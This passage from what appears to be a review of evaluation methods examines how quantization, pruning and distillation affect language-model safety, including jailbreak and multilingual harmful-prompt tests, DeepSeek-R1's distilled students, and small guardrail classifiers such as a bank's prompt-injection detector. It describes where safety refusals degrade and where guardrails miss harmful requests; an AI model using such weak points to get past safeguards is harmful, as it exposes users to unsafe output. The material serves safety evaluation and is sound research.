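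The search therefore has to cover the teacher's training data. This is possible when the teacher's developers publish that data, and Mansurov and colleagues recommend choosing such a teacher. They also recommend private tests, where researchers submit their answers and never see the correct ones. Private tests protect against a contaminated teacher only if nobody has shown the teacher the questions. Mansurov and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers had exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in about 42% of the papers reviewed, mostly by accident.

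A clean-teacher control requires training a second teacher, which a company buying a finished student can't do. It can instead write new questions that match the public test in subject and difficulty, and give both sets to the teacher and the student. Much lower scores on the new questions are a reason to suspect a leak, and the company should use those questions to measure the compression loss. It shouldn't send them to the teacher's provider under terms that allow training on them, or they will be useless for testing the next student.

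## Safety tests of compressed and distilled chat models

A compressed chat model can keep its exam scores but answer harmful requests that the original refused. The most common safety tests use harmful requests, such as asking for help with a crime, and measure how often the model complies. Others use requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first kind. Tests of social bias may check whether the model agrees with a stereotype, and privacy tests may check whether it reveals someone's e-mail address.

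Safety training, calibration text and safety tests are all mostly in English, so the tests could miss damage from compression to refusals in other languages. Some researchers have tested compressed models, and others have varied the language or wording of the prompts, but apparently nobody has compared a model with its compressed version on both native and translated safety prompts.

### When gibberish counts as safe

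A badly damaged model may answer a harmful request with nonsense. Such an answer is neither help nor a refusal, so the model's safety score depends on how the evaluator counts it.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists label answers to 1,067 English prompts. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and two quantized versions of it, one made with QUIK and the other with QuIP#. The study counted answers that were gibberish or repeated text separately, as "Error".

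| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.59% | 7.36% | 1.34% | 0.69% |
| 4-bit (QUIK) | 90.75% | 7.77% | 0.93% | 0.52% |
| 2-bit (QuIP#) | 78.81% | 13.45% | 1.44% | 6.28% |

The 2-bit model gave safe answers 11.8 points less often than the original, but only about half of the lost answers became unsafe. Nearly all the rest became gibberish. An evaluator who counts every answer as safe unless it is unsafe would report a loss of 6.1 points.

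Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but they measure whether a model can identify unsafe behavior, which evidently does not ensure that the model will refuse to help with it. Llama and a version with its refusals deliberately removed both scored 73.9% on the safety test SafetyBench, but the linguists rated only 58.7% of the modified version's answers safe.

### English prompts translated from Chinese

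Kharinaev and colleagues used only English prompts and did not examine where they came from. The prompts were from XSafety, a ten-language test that *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced, and most of XSafety's English prompts are apparently translations. XSafety combines a Chinese test covering 13 kinds of prompt with an English test covering one. Its makers translated both with Google Translate and had professionals correct the results. With 200 prompts of each kind, about 2,600 of the 2,800 English prompts would have been written first in Chinese.

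Kharinaev's team found some of the English prompts vague or dependent on cultural references, so they had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model was to refuse each prompt, discarded those below 50%, and removed other poor prompts by hand. An AI judge then scored ten quantized models on both the full and the filtered set. For nine of the ten, quantization reduced safe answers more on the filtered set. For Llama with 4-bit AWQ, safe answers fell by 0.6 points on the full set and 3.6 on the filtered one.

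This isn't evidence of a provenance effect, because the researchers chose prompts by how likely they were to be refused, not by where they came from. Splitting the existing scores by original language would be an easy first check for one, but the English-original prompts cover a different subject and there are only about 200 of them.

### Language and wording in uncompressed models

*All Languages Matter* reports that four models from 2023 were much less safe in other languages than in English. Translation alone can't explain the gap if most of the English prompts were translations too. Uneven safety training is a more likely cause.

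*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a newer test in which 75 English prompts produced no unsafe answers, while machine translations of them into five languages produced 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts. The rate ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The translated prompts differed from the originals both in language and in having been machine-translated, so either could explain the increase. Keeping only the prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed changed a language's rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, so bad translation probably does not explain the whole gap. The researchers had not checked how many errors the automatic safety classifier made in each language.

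*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) comes closer to testing provenance by comparing English prompts with translations and with versions adapted to the local culture. Translation raised the open model Olmo's rate of harmful compliance from 0% to 13.7% on one set of prompts, but Llama was most vulnerable in English. Cultural adaptation made Apertus-8B, another open model, less safe in every language shown, but made most of the other models safer in most languages. A translated test can therefore overstate or understate safety, depending on the model. However, the adapted prompts followed shared templates, so they may differ from what native speakers would write on their own.

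Neither of the 2026 papers compares an original model with a compressed one. Both vary the prompts, but their results are about safety in general, not compression loss.

### Seven compression methods in *UniComp*

*UniComp* measures compression loss. Besides Wanda, SparseGPT, AWQ and GPTQ, it covers SmoothQuant, a quantization method that stores both weights and activations in 8 bits. It also covers two distillation methods, Minitron and Low-Rank Clone, which shrink a model and then train the smaller model with the original as its teacher.

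*UniComp*'s safety score combines three tests. The first uses 1,300 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusals. The second, XSTest, checks whether the model can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. The third, misuse, consists of plainly harmful requests. All the safety prompts are in English. *UniComp* varied language only for knowledge questions, so it did not examine the origin of its safety prompts.

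Each compressed model's combined score is

$$S = \frac{100}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{s_{\text{compressed},i}}{s_{\text{original},i}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on test $i$. The original model therefore has a score of 100. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy in grade-school mathematics for comparison. "Wanda 2:4" removes two of every four weights.

| Version | Jailbreak | XSTest | Misuse | Combined | Mathematics |
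|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.97 | 57.00 | 86.97 | 100 | 76.80 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 77.85 | 59.50 | 87.14 | 98.03 | 73.31 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 37.00 | 62.00 | 88.67 | 84.42 | 71.57 |
| Wanda 2:4 | 90.97 | 65.00 | 59.54 | 95.70 | 4.40 |
| Minitron-Width | 87.90 | 63.00 | 35.60 | 84.18 | 51.63 |

*UniComp* compared 17 compressed models and found no significant correlation between retained capability and retained safety (rank correlation −0.04). The correlation with capability was at least 0.73 for truthfulness, robustness and ethics. The paper concludes that engineers cannot infer safety from performance and have to test it directly.

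That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because the combined score can hide changes in opposite directions. After Wanda 2:4 pruning, Llama refused far fewer plainly harmful requests and could hardly do arithmetic, but it kept 95.7% of its combined safety score because the other two scores rose. A damaged model that refuses less often will tend to do better on harmless requests, and one that can't follow a complicated prompt may fail to comply with a jailbreak.

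On the misuse prompts alone, the more capable versions did tend to be safer. For both Llama and Qwen, all three quantized versions, which retained the most capability overall, scored higher than every pruned or distilled version. The correlation of −0.04 also comes from only 17 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45.

The classifier that scored the jailbreak answers was right on only 8 of the 13 that people checked, partly because unusual formatting caused errors. Several jailbreak scores also match misuse scores elsewhere in the table to two decimal places. For example, 86.97 appears as two jailbreak scores and one misuse score. Such matches are unlikely between tests with different numbers of prompts, so the table may contain copying errors. If GPTQ's score of 37.00 is correct, it is the best example of the paper's point, because the GPTQ version kept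 99.9% of the original model's score on knowledge tests.

Damage from compression can also make a model seem fairer or better at protecting private information. On a test that presses the model to prefer one social group over another, the score improved from 0 for the original Llama to 44.17 for the Wanda 2:4 version. *UniComp* attributes such gains to a weaker ability to follow instructions. In a privacy test based on Enron e-mails, the pruned model fully disclosed the information in 1.25% of cases, compared with 11% for the original. Pruning may have removed the model's memory of the e-mails.

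The privacy scores contain another mistake. The leakage figure is a plain average of the refusal rate and two disclosure rates, so a model that discloses more gets a higher score. The separate columns are a better guide to privacy.

### Repairing students without their training data

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, start from the premise that distillation can make a model less truthful and less ethical. They propose a repair for cases where the developer has not released the student's training data. It needs a small set of questions, each with a good and a bad answer, and some general text to stand in for the missing data (the proxy text). The repair changes the student's weights $\theta$ in one step:

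$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$$

1. Calculate $g$, the direction in which changing the weights makes the good answers less likely and the bad ones more likely. The repair moves the other way.
2. Run the proxy text through the student to estimate $G$, which measures how much each change in the weights would alter its predictions on that text.
3. Multiply $g$ by the inverse of $G + \lambda I$. This shrinks changes that would disturb the predictions. The constant $\lambda$ prevents very large steps, and $\beta$ sets the overall size of the change.

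Suppose two weights have the same value of $g$ and $\lambda$ is 1. If $G$ is 9 for the first weight and 0 for the second, the first moves only a tenth as far. The proxy text thus protects weights much as calibration text does. If the proxy text is entirely English, it doesn't protect weights that matter only for Bengali.

Shubham and colleagues tested three GPT-2 students with up to 760 million parameters and three Qwen students with up to 1.2 billion. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and ethics with a set of everyday moral judgments. They scored the models by the log-odds of bad answers relative to good ones, so lower scores are better.

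| Student | Test | Before repair | After repair | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 760M | Ethics | −3.51 | −3.81 | 8.55% |
| GPT-2 760M | Truthfulness | 6.29 | 5.99 | 4.77% |
| Qwen 1.2B | Ethics | −3.42 | −3.71 | 8.48% |
| Qwen 1.2B | Truthfulness | 5.25 | 4.93 | 6.10% |

Perplexity rose by less than 1.6% in every experiment, so the repair did little damage on that measure. The reported percentage improvements are misleading, however. The first two rows both improved by 0.30, which cuts the odds of a bad answer by about 26%, and the percentage is larger for ethics only because the starting value was closer to zero. The truthfulness values remain well above zero, which suggests that the repaired students still favored the false answers.

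The paper shows that the students improved, but it gives no scores for the teachers, so it doesn't show whether distillation had made the students worse than their teachers or whether the repair closed any gap. It also doesn't test refusals or harmful compliance.

The researchers varied the proxy text but not the source of the test examples. For GPT-2, they used one set of instructions written mostly by a language model and another written by people. The model-written set gave equal or slightly larger gains, though the two sets also differ in other ways. For each test, they used 80% of the examples for repair and the other 20% for evaluation. The held-out examples came from the same source as the training text, as with Gowda's GlobalVoices segments, so the gains may not carry over to questions that someone else wrote.

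### DeepSeek-R1's students in Chinese

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models distilled from it, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples. Such a model could inherit weak safety behavior from its teacher or from the model it started as, so evaluators need to compare it with both.

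Two papers by a team at the telecoms company China Unicom make this possible. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the teacher. A month later, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the students and six chat models from the same families. Both used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese test based on a government standard. It has multiple-choice questions about risky content and open questions that a model should refuse. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the chat model's score, then the student's.

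| Student | Recognizes risk (%) | Refuses (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |
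| Teacher (R1) | 71.4 | 67.6 | 0.0 |

The team concludes that distillation generally weakened safety, because four of the six students were worse at recognizing risks than the corresponding chat model. But four of the six were better at it than the teacher. All six refused less often than the teacher and gave more harmful answers. Whether distillation made the models less safe therefore depends on the comparison model and the task.

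The teacher's low recognition score may be misleading. In one example about a disputed reef in the South China Sea, R1 gave an official-sounding statement instead of choosing an option. If the scoring counted such replies as wrong, R1 lost points for being cautious.

Five of the students also did not start from the chat models in the table. DeepSeek lists their starting points as the plain pretrained versions, which lacked the chat versions' safety training. For these five, the table compares two ways of training the same pretrained model. Only the 70B student started from the chat model in the table, and its scores fall between that model's and the teacher's in all three columns. This is consistent with a student inheriting from both, but the evidence comes from only one student.

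Some of the differences are tiny. The percentages imply about 463 open questions, so the 14B student's 1.3% is six harmful answers. Its drop in *responsible* answers, from 63.7% to 50.5%, is much too large to be due to chance. On average, the students refused 59.4% of the questions and gave harmful answers to 3.1%. If those categories don't overlap, more than a third of the answers were neither, and the published totals don't show how many of these were sensible or incoherent.

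These results are all for Chinese prompts, so they don't show the effect of the test data's origin. Researchers have tested the teacher in more languages. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) introduces a test with 3,100 cases in both Chinese and English and uses it on R1. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a test translated into 50 languages, on which R1 earned 74.2% of the possible safety score, or 85.9% with an added risk control system. A downloaded student may not have the same protection. Neither test measures how much safety is lost between R1 and its students.

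### A test built from the teacher's refusals

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied a different kind of refusal, R1's censorship of topics that are politically sensitive in China. They collected questions from Reddit and Twitter and generated others with GPT-4o. They removed any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe and kept only those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 English prompts. They then ran these prompts on the six students to test whether the censorship had survived distillation.

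Choosing prompts by the teacher's behavior biases the comparison between teacher and student. Suppose R1 censors each of a set of candidate prompts 80% of the time. The test keeps only the prompts R1 censored during selection, so R1 scores 100%. A student that censors at the same rate would score 80% and appear to have lost a fifth of the behavior. Running the teacher again on the final prompts and using the second score corrects this bias.

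R1 responded with a standard pro-government statement in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in the other 2.7%, so a search for phrases like "I cannot answer" would have missed almost all the censorship. The share of open refusals was 7.8% for the GPT-4o questions and 1.0% for those from Twitter. These two sets of prompts differed in origin, but also in length and probably in topic. Naseh and colleagues also tested R1, the teacher, with prompts translated into other languages, but did not do this for the students.

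### Distilled refusals in ten languages

The best multilingual evidence on students comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They tried to make three existing models safer by training them on OpenAI's o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 XSafety prompts, then tested them on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after training. The first group of languages is Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and the second is Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, for which models have much less training text.

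| Model | All | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (o1-mini) | 3.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 → 13.9 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 20.2 → 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 7.2 → 25.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 8.0 → 14.1 |

All three models gave more unsafe answers after learning from a safer teacher. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the teacher's more nuanced answers. A third of its responses discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing, and without those examples the increase in unsafe answers shrank or even reversed. Training on a narrow task may also have made the models forget earlier safety training.

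The increase was about four points larger in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones for Gemma and Qwen, but not for Llama. With roughly 945 answers per group, a gap of that size is about the largest that chance would plausibly produce.

Llama's result again shows why incoherent answers need a separate category. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, its unsafe answers did not increase significantly, but its safe answers fell significantly and were replaced by "invalid" ones. Measuring only the rate of unsafe answers would have missed this change.

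The student models stayed the same size, so this is distillation without compression. The study varied language, but it did not compare native with translated prompts in the same language. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and people checked a sample of 300. The scoring also involved translation, because the checkers read Google's English translations of answers in low-resource languages. A poor translation could make a clear refusal look incoherent, or make nonsense readable. AI judges can also prefer translated wording, as described in the section on human ratings.

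### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of Aji and Heafield's machine translation comparison for harmful requests, with or without quantization, so it is unknown whether safety tests with translated prompts overestimate or underestimate the damage from compression.

To find out, researchers could have Bengali speakers write one set of prompts (set A) and English speakers another (set B). Each set would contain harmful requests and similar harmless ones. Professionals would translate both sets into the other language, and the original and compressed models would answer all four versions. Let $R$ be the increase in harmful answers after compression. The effect of native rather than translated wording is then

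$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(R_{A,\text{Bengali}} - R_{B,\text{Bengali}}) - (R_{A,\text{English}} - R_{B,\text{English}})\right]$$

These are invented increases, in percentage points:

| Language of the test | Set A, written in Bengali | Set B, written in English |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 9 | 5 |
| English | 4 | 2 |

In Bengali, compression did 4 points more damage on the native prompts (set A) than on the translated ones. It also did 2 points more damage on set A in English, where set A is the translated set, so set A's topics must be harder. The formula gives $t$ = ½ × (4 − 2) = 1, so native wording accounts for one point of the Bengali gap and the topics for the other three. This assumes that the topics make the same difference in both languages and that translation has the same effect in both directions.

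Speakers of the language would label each answer as a refusal, another safe answer, a harmful answer or an incoherent answer, without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers should also calculate $t$ for incoherent answers and for refusals of harmless requests. They could also copy the controls in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), which tests the same items in every language, excludes prompts that the translator left in English, and checks that the models answer in the language of the prompt.

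If compression changes whether an answer is harmful on 12% of prompts, independently in each version, about 1,150 harmful prompts per set would be enough to distinguish a $t$ of two points from zero. XSafety already has more than that in each language. However, its Bengali prompts are translations, and finding people to write original ones would be difficult.

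## Small safety classifiers tested on synthetic prompts

Many companies supplement a chat model's own refusals with a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens each request before it reaches the model, or each answer before it reaches the user. A guardrail runs on every message, so it has to use little compute, and engineers often train a small model to reproduce a large model's labels. This is distillation in which the small model learns to produce labels instead of translations. The large model often writes the requests too, so patterns in its writing can end up in both the training data and the test.

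### How a generator's habits enter the test

A typical project has four steps:

1. Engineers write a policy that says what the guardrail should block.
2. A large model, the generator, writes requests that break the policy and harmless requests that don't.
3. The same model, or another one, labels each request.
4. Engineers train the small classifier on most of the requests and test it on the rest.

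The test requests are new, but they share the generator's style. Suppose the generator writes harmful requests as long, polite paragraphs with an excuse, and harmless ones as short questions. A classifier could then do well on the test by length alone, and would miss a real user's blunt, six-word harmful request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware's report on its own guardrails, warns that generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform, which inflates apparent accuracy. Astroware's developers imitate the style of real text and pair every type of harmful request with harmless ones on the same topic, in similar vocabulary. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) also uses pairs, and takes them from 74 open models, which should make any one model's style less useful as a clue.

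Labels can bias the results just as wording can. If the teacher also labelled the test, a classifier that copies the teacher's mistakes will have them scored as correct, much as models benefited from marking their own translation tests.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their classifiers against human labels but still used generated text. The classifiers look for eight behaviors in chatbot answers that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions. For seven of the eight, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and labelled the answers from three other chat models. A person who checked 644 of the answers agreed with 92.4% of the machine labels, so a classifier that copied those labels perfectly would still be wrong about 8% of the time on that sample.

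On held-out answers with human labels, the simplest classifier had an F1 score of 0.744, and the large models that supplied the training labels had 0.771. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most of the cases and most of what it flags is correct. The compression loss was only 0.027, but all the answers were responses to generated prompts. The team also ran the classifiers on real conversations, but nobody had labelled those for the eight behaviors, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

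### *Fence* and its real test queries

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) avoided this problem by testing only on real queries. They work at the bank JPMorgan Chase and built guardrails for two of its applications. One detects prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions) in a search engine for financial reports. The other detects off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot.

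| Data | Harmless queries | Unsafe queries | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, prompt injection | 500 real | 500 generated | Selection from logs; generator's instructions |
| Training, off-topic | 250 real | 250 generated | Selection from logs; generator's instructions |
| Validation | Real | Generated | As in training |
| Test, prompt injection | 467 real | 114 real | Human annotators |
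| Test, off-topic | 154 real | 46 real | Human annotators |

In the training data, every harmless query is real and every unsafe one is generated. A classifier could therefore learn to distinguish human from machine writing instead of learning the policy. To make the two harder to tell apart, the team used a second language model as a discriminator, which compared a real query with a generated one and explained which was which. A third component, the optimizer, used these explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions so that its next queries looked more realistic.

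At first, the team let the discriminator's instructions change too. They drifted from "which query is synthetic?" towards "which query is harmful?", because the synthetic query in every pair was also the harmful one. The team then kept those instructions fixed. A small classifier trained on the same data could make the opposite mistake and learn to detect synthetic queries instead of harmful ones.

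The table gives results on the real test queries. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for harmless and unsafe queries, so it penalizes a model that labels every query harmless.

| Model | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Nomic, trained | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
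| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The untrained Gemma scored exactly the same as a model that always answers "safe". A trained classifier that had only learned to recognize machine writing would also have scored the same, because none of the test queries were machine-written. The trained Gemma did far better on prompt injection, so the generator's style can't explain that result, and there is no reason to suspect that style inflated the score.

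The off-topic guardrail was much weaker. Its scores imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and raised about 24 false alarms. Always answering "safe" would have been slightly more accurate. When the team skipped the discriminator and generated the training queries in one pass, macro F1 fell to 0.45 for off-topic questions and 0.86 for prompt injection. This fits the idea that classifiers trained on obviously synthetic text learn the wrong distinction, although the optimized queries may also have been better in other ways.

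The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less convincing. Its scores imply that it caught only about two of the 46 off-topic questions, and it should have caught more if given a clear definition of the topic. GPT-5.2 worked from a prompt written by another model, while the small models were trained on hundreds of the bank's own queries. Small classifiers can evidently beat a large model used this way, but a careful engineer might get much better results from the large model.

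Lakara and colleagues don't report scores on the validation data. Those scores would have shown how much a test with generated queries exaggerates performance on real ones.

### Flag rates on three kinds of self-harm prompt

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran prompts from several sources through the same three guardrails, which they call Guard Models A, B and C. The human-written self-harm text came from a dataset for detecting suicidal thoughts on social media forums. A language model acting as a tester wrote the generic synthetic prompts to challenge a safety filter. The NodeSyn prompts were more complex. To produce them, a fine-tuned model broke the subject into three levels of topics, another step added details such as a country and a type of user, and a language model then wrote the query.

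The paper gives the percentage of prompts that each guardrail let through. Subtracting from 100 gives the flag rates:

| Guardrail | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.4% | 64.4% | 27.1% |
| B | 86.3% | 88.8% | 43.7% |
| C | 59.7% | 98.0% | 52.9% |

Guard Model C flagged the smallest share of the human-written text and the largest share of each kind of synthetic prompt. A company that tested it only on generic synthetic prompts would think it was almost perfect.

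These figures don't measure accuracy, because Rashid and colleagues count every prompt as unsafe and so treat every unflagged prompt as a failure. Their reviewers checked that the prompts were about self-harm (about 2% were not), but not that a guardrail should block them. The instructions for writing NodeSyn prompts call for the concerns and language of groups such as healthcare professionals and researchers, not for harmful requests. All the queries about previous self-harm episodes, for instance, involved healthcare professionals, and a guardrail shouldn't block a nurse's question about how to talk to a patient.

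Suppose that 50 of 100 prompts should be blocked. A guardrail that flags 27 of those 50 and nothing else is right on 77 prompts. Another flags 53 prompts, but only 25 of them should be blocked, so it is right on 47. The second has almost twice the flag rate and is much less accurate. To compare the guardrails, people would have to label each prompt, and the test would need harmless prompts from each source.

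A language model rated an average of 16.5% of four chat models' answers to the NodeSyn prompts as unsafe, while the guardrails flagged between 0.6% and 4.2%. Rashid and colleagues attribute the gap to the guardrails, but the language model also penalized answers that left out sources of help, which a guardrail designed to detect dangerous content may not flag. Human reviewers found errors in 8.6% of a sample of 700 ratings from the self-harm and medical experiments.

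### Leaving out one dataset at a time

With labelled data from several sources, evaluators can measure how well a classifier copes with an unfamiliar one. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on every dataset except one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until each dataset has had its turn. The score for dataset $D_i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\text{trained without } D_i},\; D_i\right)$$

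An ordinary random split puts some of each dataset in both training and test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares this with leaving whole datasets out of training, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. The classifiers are small models that take a larger model's internal activations as input. In the main experiment, the larger model was Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Guessing would give 0.5.

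Six of the datasets had an official test portion. The table compares accuracy on that portion with accuracy after leaving out the whole dataset:

| Dataset | Trained on the same source | Source left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples, so the gaps between them are approximate. They range from about 1 to 25 points, so an average would be a poor estimate of the gap for any particular source.

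One likely cause is that many datasets contain only harmless or only malicious prompts. The Enron e-mails are all harmless, for example, so a classifier can learn that anything formatted like them is safe. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time. But the gap also appeared on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, and removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the AUC. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

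Leaving out one dataset at a time can also overestimate accuracy on new data when datasets are similar. AdvBench and HarmBench contain similar harmful requests. Average accuracy on them was 71.1% when one was left out at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. If two synthetic datasets came from the same generator, evaluators should leave them out together.

### *CorrectGuard* on 13 datasets

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, used the method to test a checker, a second model that predicts whether a guardrail's decision is right. They designed the test with companies in mind whose privacy rules stop staff from reading users' messages. They left datasets out of the checker's training and did not retrain the guardrails. In the results below, the checker is GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples from the other datasets. "Accuracy with checker" is the share of decisions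 that the checker correctly judged to be right or wrong. All percentages are averages that weight each dataset equally.

| Guardrail | Accuracy alone | False alarms | Missed | Accuracy with checker | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 10% | 59% | 84.0% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 7% | 46% | 76.1% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 6% | 49% | 81.5% | 10 of 13 |

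The checker raised Qwen3Guard's average by 8.5 points but helped on fewer than half of the datasets, so the average gain must come from large gains on a few of them. It did not improve Granite Guardian's results on e-mail attacks (LLMail) or ordinary instructions (OpenOrca). GPT-5.4 may also be judging each prompt from scratch, in which case the gain mostly reflects a stronger classifier. Smaller checkers did less well, and one based on Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse than accepting every decision by Qwen3Guard or GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

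The smaller checkers give a probability that each decision is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, their average confidence differed from the true accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that such a model can pick out decisions that need review but can't reliably estimate a guardrail's accuracy in deployment.

### The missing test with a second generator

No published study appears to train a small safety classifier on one generator's prompts and then test it separately on human-written prompts and on another generator's. In the closest evidence, several factors change at once. *HaloGuard*'s smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, was trained on synthetic prompts and averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven outside benchmarks, ahead of open guardrails with up to 27 billion parameters. This is good evidence that what a model learns from synthetic prompts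 can carry over to other text. The company attributes most of the remaining missed cases to wrong labels in the benchmarks, a claim that someone independent should check.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard 8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts but 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts also used professional-sounding excuses, so they may just have been harder. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports an average macro F1 of 0.92 on a synthetic hate-speech test, broadly similar scores on human-written tests, but much lower scores on a collection of tweets.

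Researchers could isolate the generator's effect by adapting the two-teacher experiment suggested above for translation students. They would train two identical classifiers, each on prompts from a different generator, and test both on new prompts from each generator and from people. People would label all the prompts, and every test set should have the same share of harmful ones. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains on four sources of jailbreak data and tests on five others, but jailbreaks make up most of its held-out test, so accuracy on that test isn't comparable with accuracy on a more balanced random split.

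### Few harmful requests, many false alarms

The share of harmful requests matters even more in deployment. If $\pi$ is that share, $r$ is the proportion of harmful requests that the guardrail catches, and $f$ is the proportion of harmless ones that it flags by mistake, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct. If 100 of 10,000 real requests are harmful, the same guardrail raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% are correct.

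Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Beyond Simulations* from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company that employs several of them. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. An AI judge flagged all six but also wrongly flagged five of the other 594, so just over half of its 11 alarms were correct. If the sample had contained equal numbers of risky and safe conversations, the same error rates would have made 99% of alarms correct. Six cases are also too few to measure precisely how often the judge misses risk. The 95% confidence interval for the share of risky conversations it catches runs from 54% to 100%.

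Training on real data doesn't guarantee a good safety classifier either. Ash's classifier was trained on real usage, but clinicians confirmed 80 cases that it had missed in 20,000 conversations. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

When harmful requests are rare, a classifier's precision depends heavily on the kind of harmless text it sees. Fomin's main classifier, tested on sources it had not trained on, wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly's general questions but 17.4% of the Enron e-mails. If 1% of requests were harmful and the classifier caught 80% of them, about 67% of its alarms would be correct on text like Dolly and 4% on text like the e-mails. A company can measure its own false-alarm rate by running the guardrail on a few thousand real messages and having people check the flagged ones. To estimate what the guardrail misses, those people also have to check some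 of the messages it let through.
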